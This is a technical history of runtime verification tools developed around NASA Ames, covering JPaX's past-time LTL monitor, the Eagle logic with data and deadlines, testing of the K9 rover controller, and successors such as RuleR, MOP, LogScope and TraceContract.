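The monitor for past-time LTL was based on an algorithm for future-time formulas that Rosu and Havelund developed in *Synthesizing Dynamic Programming Algorithms from Linear Temporal Logic Formulae* (2001). The algorithm used dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller problems. It was fast, but it read the trace backwards, so it could only work offline. For past-time formulas, the same method can read the trace forwards.

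The method works because the monitor never has to look back more than one state. "Green has occurred" is true now if the light is green now or the formula was true in the previous state. "F since G" is true now if G holds now, or if F holds now and "F since G" was true in the previous state.

Take the requirement that whenever the light is red, it has been green earlier. It has four subformulas, counting the whole formula as one, and each gets a lower number than its own parts:

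- 0: red → green earlier
- 1: red
- 2: green earlier
- 3: green

The monitor keeps two arrays of bits. `now` holds the value of each subformula in the current state, and `pre` holds the values from the previous state. For each new state, the monitor fills in `now` from the highest number to the lowest:

```
now[3] = green
now[2] = now[3] or pre[2]
now[1] = red
now[0] = not now[1] or now[2]
```

If `now[0]` is false, the monitor reports a violation. It then copies `now` into `pre` and waits for the next state. On the trace yellow, red, green, red, the values are:

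| State | now[3]: green | now[2]: green earlier | now[1]: red | now[0]: whole formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, violation |
| green | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first red breaks the rule because the light has not yet been green. The second red is fine because `pre[2]` still records the green before it.

The first state has no predecessor, so the monitor needs a rule for what came before it. JPaX treats the past as if nothing had changed before monitoring began, which mirrors its rule for the end of a trace. Havelund and Rosu considered making every "previously" formula false in the first state, but this would give strange results. For example, "previously the gate was up" and "previously the gate was down" would both be false.

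The running time is proportional to n × m for a trace of n events and a formula of size m. The two arrays take two bits per subformula, or 2(m + 1) bits in total, however long the trace is. The traffic example uses eight bits, but only `pre[2]` affects the next step, so one bit of memory would be enough. In general, one bit per temporal operator is enough. One of Havelund and Rosu's own examples has nine subformulas but needs only three bits from the previous state.

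After this optimisation, most of the remaining computation is evaluating the program's conditions. Havelund and Rosu therefore wrote a Maude procedure that generates every correct way of arranging the tests and picks the shortest. The number of arrangements can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, but this work happens before the run. They also suggested building such monitors in hardware to enforce safety requirements on physical devices.

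### Which kind of monitor to use

Havelund and Rosu recommended rewriting for trying out new logics, or for logics that change from one application to the next. Rewriting requires an engine such as Maude, which may not be available on an embedded system. Generated code is the better choice if the monitor has to be fast or run inside the program. Generating code from a past-time formula takes time proportional to the formula's size, whereas building a state machine from a future-time formula may take exponential time.

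By May 2001 they had begun to doubt that future-time LTL was the best formalism for monitoring, mainly because its verdicts at the end of a run could be hard to interpret. They suggested that past-time LTL, interval logics, real-time logics or a logic not yet discovered might be better. This was a belief they formed during their experiments, not a measured result, but the traffic example supports it. The future-time formula rejects a harmless run that stops on green, while the past-time formula accepts it.

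A past-time monitor gives a definite answer in every state, so it can check only safety requirements. It cannot check "every request eventually gets an answer", because that requirement has no deadline and so there is no state in which the program has definitely broken it. Engineers can avoid this problem by adding a time limit, but JPaX's two logics could not express one. Past-time logic also still requires people to write formulas, which had put off the testers in the rover experiment.

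Three later systems used JPaX's past-time algorithm: MOP, a framework from Rosu's group that lets users choose among specification languages; MonPoly, a monitor for a temporal logic with data and time limits; and DejaVu, which Havelund helped to develop. All three can check events that carry data, such as the name of a file that the program opens, which JPaX's logics could not. DejaVu still computes each subformula's value from the current and previous states, but instead of a single bit it stores a compact representation of all the data values for which the subformula is true.

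## Eagle: monitoring properties about data and time

JPaX's formulas could not include data, so to require that a program open every file before writing to it, a user would have needed separate conditions for each file and would have had to know all the files before the run. Deadlines raised a similar problem, because a monitor has to store the time when each one began.

By 2003 the Ames group had several logics, each with its own algorithm, and other groups had more. In *Rule-Based Runtime Verification*, presented in January 2004, Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues therefore proposed Eagle, a single small logic in which users could define the others.

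Eagle draws heavily on METATEM, an earlier language of Barringer's that executes temporal formulas as rules of the form "if this held in the past, do this now and that later". METATEM has to construct a trace that obeys the rules, and must backtrack when a choice leaves no way to obey them. Eagle never has to backtrack because it only checks an existing trace.

### Rules instead of built-in operators

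In LTL, "always F" means that F holds now and "always F" holds in the next state. Eagle's users write such equations themselves, as rules:

```
max Always(Form F) = F ∧ ○Always(F)
min Eventually(Form F) = F ∨ ○Eventually(F)
```

`Form` marks a parameter that is a formula. Parameters can also be data, such as numbers. The simplest formulas are Java expressions about a state object, which the user defines and which changes with each event.

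Eagle has only three built-in temporal operators. "Next" (○) and "previous" (⊙) apply a formula to the state after or before the current one. Concatenation, written F1 · F2, is true if the trace can be cut in two so that F1 is true of the first part and F2 of the second.

A rule evaluated beyond either end of the trace counts as true if it is declared `max` and false if it is declared `min`. `Always` is a `max` rule because no later state can violate it once the trace is over. `Eventually` is a `min` rule because the event it requires can no longer occur. Plain conditions also count as false beyond the trace, whereas JPaX acts as if the last state repeated forever.

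The requirement "whenever `x` is positive, `y` later equals that value of `x`", where "later" includes the present state, needs a data parameter:

```
min R(int k) = Eventually(y == k)
mon M = Always(x > 0 → R(x))
```

The word `mon` marks the formula to monitor. Whenever `x` is positive, the monitor applies R to its current value, and `k` keeps that value even after `x` changes. Here is a run of three states:

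| State | What the monitor requires afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| x = 3, y = 0 | M, and eventually y == 3 |
| x = 5, y = 0 | M, eventually y == 3, and eventually y == 5 |
| x = 0, y = 3 | M, and eventually y == 5 |
| end of trace | M counts as true, but "eventually y == 5" counts as false |

The third state meets the first obligation, but nothing meets the second, so Eagle prints a warning. If a formula becomes false during the run, Eagle reports an error at once and stops monitoring that formula.

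### Remembering the past without storing the trace

Eagle monitors a trace with three functions. `eval(F, s)` takes a formula and a new state and returns what the rest of the trace must satisfy, as JPaX's rewriting equations did. `value(F)` returns the verdict at the end of the trace. These two would be enough if formulas referred only to the future, because `eval(○F, s)` could return F.

The third function, `update`, handles formulas about the past. If F contains a "previous" operator, the monitor has to record something about the current state before passing F to the next one, so `eval(○F, s)` returns `update(F, s)` instead of F. The monitor keeps a placeholder for every subformula under a "previous" operator. `update` evaluates the subformula in the current state and stores the result in the placeholder, and `eval` reads it one state later.

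JPaX's past-time monitor did much the same with its array of old bits. Eagle's task is harder because the result may depend on a value that the program hasn't produced yet. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues illustrate this in *EAGLE Monitors by Collecting Facts and Generating Obligations* with the requirement that whenever `x` is positive, the current state or an earlier one has `z` positive and `y` equal to the present `x`.

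1. In the first state, x = 0, y = 3 and z = 1. The monitor doesn't yet know which value `k` it will have to look for, so it stores the unfinished test "3 = k".
2. In the second state, x = 0, y = 5 and z = 2. The stored test becomes "3 = k or 5 = k".
3. In the third state, x = 2, y = 2 and z = 0. Now `k` is 2, so the stored test fails. The present state doesn't help either, because `z` is not positive. The monitor reports a violation.

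The monitor has thrown away the states themselves, but it has kept every value of `y` that might matter later.

### Deadlines, nesting and counting

Eagle needs no special machinery for time, because a time stamp is just another number. "Whenever P occurs, Q must occur within 10 seconds" takes two rules besides `Always`:

```
min EventuallyAbs(float t, Form F) =
    currentTime() ≤ t ∧ (¬F → ○EventuallyAbs(t, F))
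min EventuallyRel(float t, Form F) =
    EventuallyAbs(currentTime() + t, F)
mon M = Always(P → EventuallyRel(10, Q))
```

If P occurs at 100 seconds, `EventuallyRel` sets a deadline of 110 seconds. `EventuallyAbs` then checks in each state that the deadline has not passed, until Q occurs. The monitor checks the time only when it receives a state, so if the program stops emitting events at 105 seconds, the monitor won't detect the missed deadline until the next event or the end of the trace.

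Concatenation makes it possible to check nesting. Suppose that every login needs a matching logout and that there may never have been more logouts than logins:

```
max Match() = (login · Match() · logout · Match()) ∨ Empty()
```

A trace is well matched if it is empty, or if it consists of a login, a well-matched trace, a logout and another well-matched trace. No finite state machine can check this, because any number of logins may be open at once.

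The version above makes two small corrections that the rule published by Barringer and colleagues needs to work under Eagle's definitions. They declared the rule `min`, which would make it false for an empty stretch, so the recursion could never end successfully. They also used `login` as a plain condition, which is true of any stretch that begins with a login, however long. The corrected version requires `login` and `logout` to cover exactly one event each, because otherwise a login, a second login and a single logout would pass.

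A rule can also use its parameters as counters. With two counters, it can require that a condition hold in at least 90% of the states, a kind of statistic Havelund and Rosu had found lacking in JPaX. In *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, Barringer and colleagues also wrote JPaX's deadlock search as Eagle rules, with threads and locks as parameters, though only for cycles of two locks. A second version of the rules called Java code that stored each nested pair of locks and looked for the same pair in reverse order.

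### What Eagle costs

For LTL with both past and future operators, Barringer and colleagues proved that processing each new state takes at most O(m² · 2<sup>m</sup> · log m) space and O(m⁴ · 2<sup>2m</sup> · log² m) time, where m is the size of the original formula. Neither bound depends on the length of the trace.

The exponential growth comes from how Eagle simplifies formulas. Its first implementation used the same standard form as JPaX, in which each formula is a combination of "and" groups and duplicates cancel out. Apart from plain conditions, the members of these groups are temporal subformulas of the original formula. There are at most m of them, so there are at most 2<sup>m</sup> different groups. Some exponential growth is unavoidable for future-time LTL, for which Sen, Rosu and Agha had proved a lower bound of about 2<sup>√m</sup>. For formulas with only past-time operators, however,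 JPaX's specialised algorithm is guaranteed to need only one bit of memory per temporal operator.

Time limits increase the resources that monitoring needs. *Combining test case generation and runtime verification* (Artho, Barringer and colleagues, 2005) gives a bound of 2<sup>O(m)</sup> for metric temporal logic with whole-number limits, where m now includes the sum of all the limits. A 10-second limit therefore adds a thousand times as much to m when the formula states it in milliseconds instead of seconds. With real-number limits, the bound also depends on the shortest gap between two events.

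None of these guarantees covers full Eagle. Once formulas contain data, their size can grow with the trace, as the stored test did in the example with `y`. The monitor can merge two copies of "eventually y == 3", but it has to keep "eventually y == 3" and "eventually y == 5" as separate formulas. In a long run with many different values, it may therefore have to rewrite a very large formula at every step.

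### Testing the K9 rover

The K9 rover executive was a realistic program on which the group could try Eagle. In the controlled experiment, the runtime analysis team had found writing formulas for every plan a burden. *Experiments with Test Case Generation and Runtime Analysis*, by Artho, Drusinsky and colleagues, drew on the same experiment and proposed generating both the plans and the formulas. At that stage, Java PathFinder generated the plans, people still wrote the formulas, and DBRover checked them.

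Artho and colleagues wrote that this approach easily found most of the plan bugs, more than any other technique. The tool gets less credit in the fuller account of the experiment, because the team found many of those bugs by reading printed output.

The automated system was called X9, for "explorer of K9". A Java program described every valid plan up to a given size, leaving open the number of tasks and how they were nested. The group had PathFinder check the false claim that this program could never complete a valid plan, and used each counterexample as a plan to test.

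To avoid trying every possible time limit, PathFinder used symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and collects the constraints on them, such as "the earliest start comes before the latest start". A solver then always took the first numbers it found that satisfied the constraints, so X9 did not target limits at the edge of what the plan language allowed.

X9 also generated Eagle formulas for each plan. In one sample plan, a drive lasts 20 seconds in simulation but has to finish between 10 and 16 seconds after it starts, so X9 generated the formula "if this drive starts, it must eventually fail". The controller ran the plan with a simulator in place of the rover's hardware, and Eagle checked the trace. The group had instrumented the C++ code by hand in a few places to report when each task started, succeeded or failed. After that, everything ran automatically, and the controller's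 developer carried out the tests himself.

The group first put known errors into the controller. One made a task fail instead of running if the previous task ended within a certain period after the later one was due to start. X9 found this error immediately. The error depended on timing, but the formula that caught it needed no time limit because it only required the task to succeed.

X9 also found a previously unknown error. The controller did not enforce minimum durations, so a task that finished too early counted as a success when it should have failed. Barringer and colleagues printed a sample trace in which the plan required the first task to last between 1 and 30 seconds, but the task started at 2,407 milliseconds and succeeded at 2,440, 33 milliseconds later. The developers did not fix the error straight away, and it reappeared during a field test of the rover.

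The four papers that report this error describe it differently:

| Paper | Account of the error |
| --- | --- |
| *Rule-Based Runtime Verification* | one task did not recognise that another had ended too early; found in the first run |
| *EAGLE Monitors by Collecting Facts and Generating Obligations* | the same description; the first test used about 300 cases, and earlier formulas without time limits had missed the error |
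| *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE* | the controller did not check minimum durations; the error later appeared in a field test |
| *Combining test case generation and runtime verification* | the developers had overlooked a feature; the error appeared in a field test before they corrected it |

The papers almost certainly describe the same error, since the third refers to the experiment in the first. The explanation of why earlier tests missed it is less convincing. Barringer and colleagues say the earlier experiments used no time limits, but the formulas printed in the paper on those experiments include some, such as a minimum duration of one second for a drive. The later tests may have found the error because they used more plans or a different version of the controller.

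A preliminary version of the system, without generated plans, had already found a deadlock and a data race in the controller. The developer had suspected the race but not confirmed it. The trace showed how the threads read and wrote the variable, and he redesigned the way the threads communicated.

This is good evidence that generated formulas can find real errors, but it comes from one program that suited the method unusually well. A plan specifies what should happen, so it was easy to turn into formulas. The formulas still covered only part of the plan language and did not check, for instance, that a task started only once. Artho and colleagues expected other kinds of programs to be harder.

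The group had already encountered such a program in a spacecraft's fault protection system, which responds to signs of trouble on board. For that system, it was simpler to write requirements that held for every input. A short Python program generated random sequences of commands, and JPaX checked the resulting traces. The group found a bug that was also present in a version that had flown in space. They found some of the bugs while writing the requirements, before any monitor ran.

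### Hawk, RuleR and MOP

Eagle's users had to add instrumentation by hand and keep the state object up to date. d'Amorim and Havelund (2005), in *Event-Based Runtime Verification of Java Programs*, automated both steps with Hawk, which translates its own formulas into Eagle rules and generates the instrumentation for a Java program. Hawk can finally express the requirement about files:

```
Always([file?.write(*)] Previously(<file.open()> true))
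```

The question mark stores the file the program is writing to under the name `file`. Square brackets mean "if this event occurs, the rest must hold", and angle brackets mean "this event occurs and the rest holds". The property therefore requires the program to have opened a file before writing to it. Hawk could observe only method calls and returns, and d'Amorim and Havelund left the slowdown from monitoring for later research.

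Speed was the reason for the next change. Barringer, Rydeheard and Havelund (2007), in *Rule systems for run-time monitoring*, reported that real applications had exposed Eagle's inefficiency, especially when it had to rewrite large formulas. Their replacement, RuleR, mostly switches simple rules on and off. For example, two rules can monitor "a since b":

- r1, which is always active: if b holds, make r2 active in the next state.
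- r2: if a holds, keep r2 active in the next state.

If r2 is active, "a since b" was true in the previous state. The monitor only has to remember which rules are active, but if a rule offers a choice, it may have to follow several possibilities at once. Barringer and colleagues said this method was faster than Eagle but gave no measurements in that short summary. The full version, *Rule Systems for Run-time Monitoring* (Barringer, Rydeheard and Havelund, 2010), added parameters to the rules, which made RuleR as expressive as Eagle with data.

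Rosu's group had meanwhile taken a different approach to data in MOP. Eagle keeps all the data in one formula, whereas MOP divides the trace into slices. If a requirement concerns files, each file gets its own slice, containing only the events that involve it, and a separate monitor checks each slice. Because these monitors don't have to handle data, MOP can let the user choose the specification language. The drawback is that a program that opens a million files may need a million monitors, and much of the later work on MOP went into managing them efficiently.

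### From logics to engineers' tools

Havelund later moved to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he worked on tests for the software of the Mars rover Curiosity. Barringer, Groce and colleagues wrote in *An Entry Point for Formal Methods* (2010) that runtime verification had seen little use on real systems and often faltered because of the cost and complexity of instrumentation. Curiosity's software already produced detailed logs, so they analysed those instead. Their tool, LogScope, had a deliberately simple temporal logic with data, which it translated into state machines. Test engineers already analysed logs with Python scripts, so LogScope was written in Python and its specifications could include Python code. A later version, *LogScope V2*, generates C++ and can monitor C and C++ programs as they run.

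TraceContract, a library for the programming language Scala, went further towards ordinary programming than Eagle, which let users call Java from inside a logic. TraceContract's users write temporal requirements inside a program and can use the whole language whenever the logic is not enough. Barringer and Havelund argued in *TRACECONTRACT* that for some kinds of trace analysis the best tool is a high-level programming language with temporal constructs added.

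Engineers at Ames soon used the library for LADEE, a probe that orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014. NASA missions have flight rules, which restrict the commands that controllers may send to a spacecraft. The LADEE flight rule checker expressed these rules in Scala with TraceContract (Kurklu and Havelund, 2020). The trace was the sequence of commands itself, so the checker needed no instrumentation and did not slow any program down.
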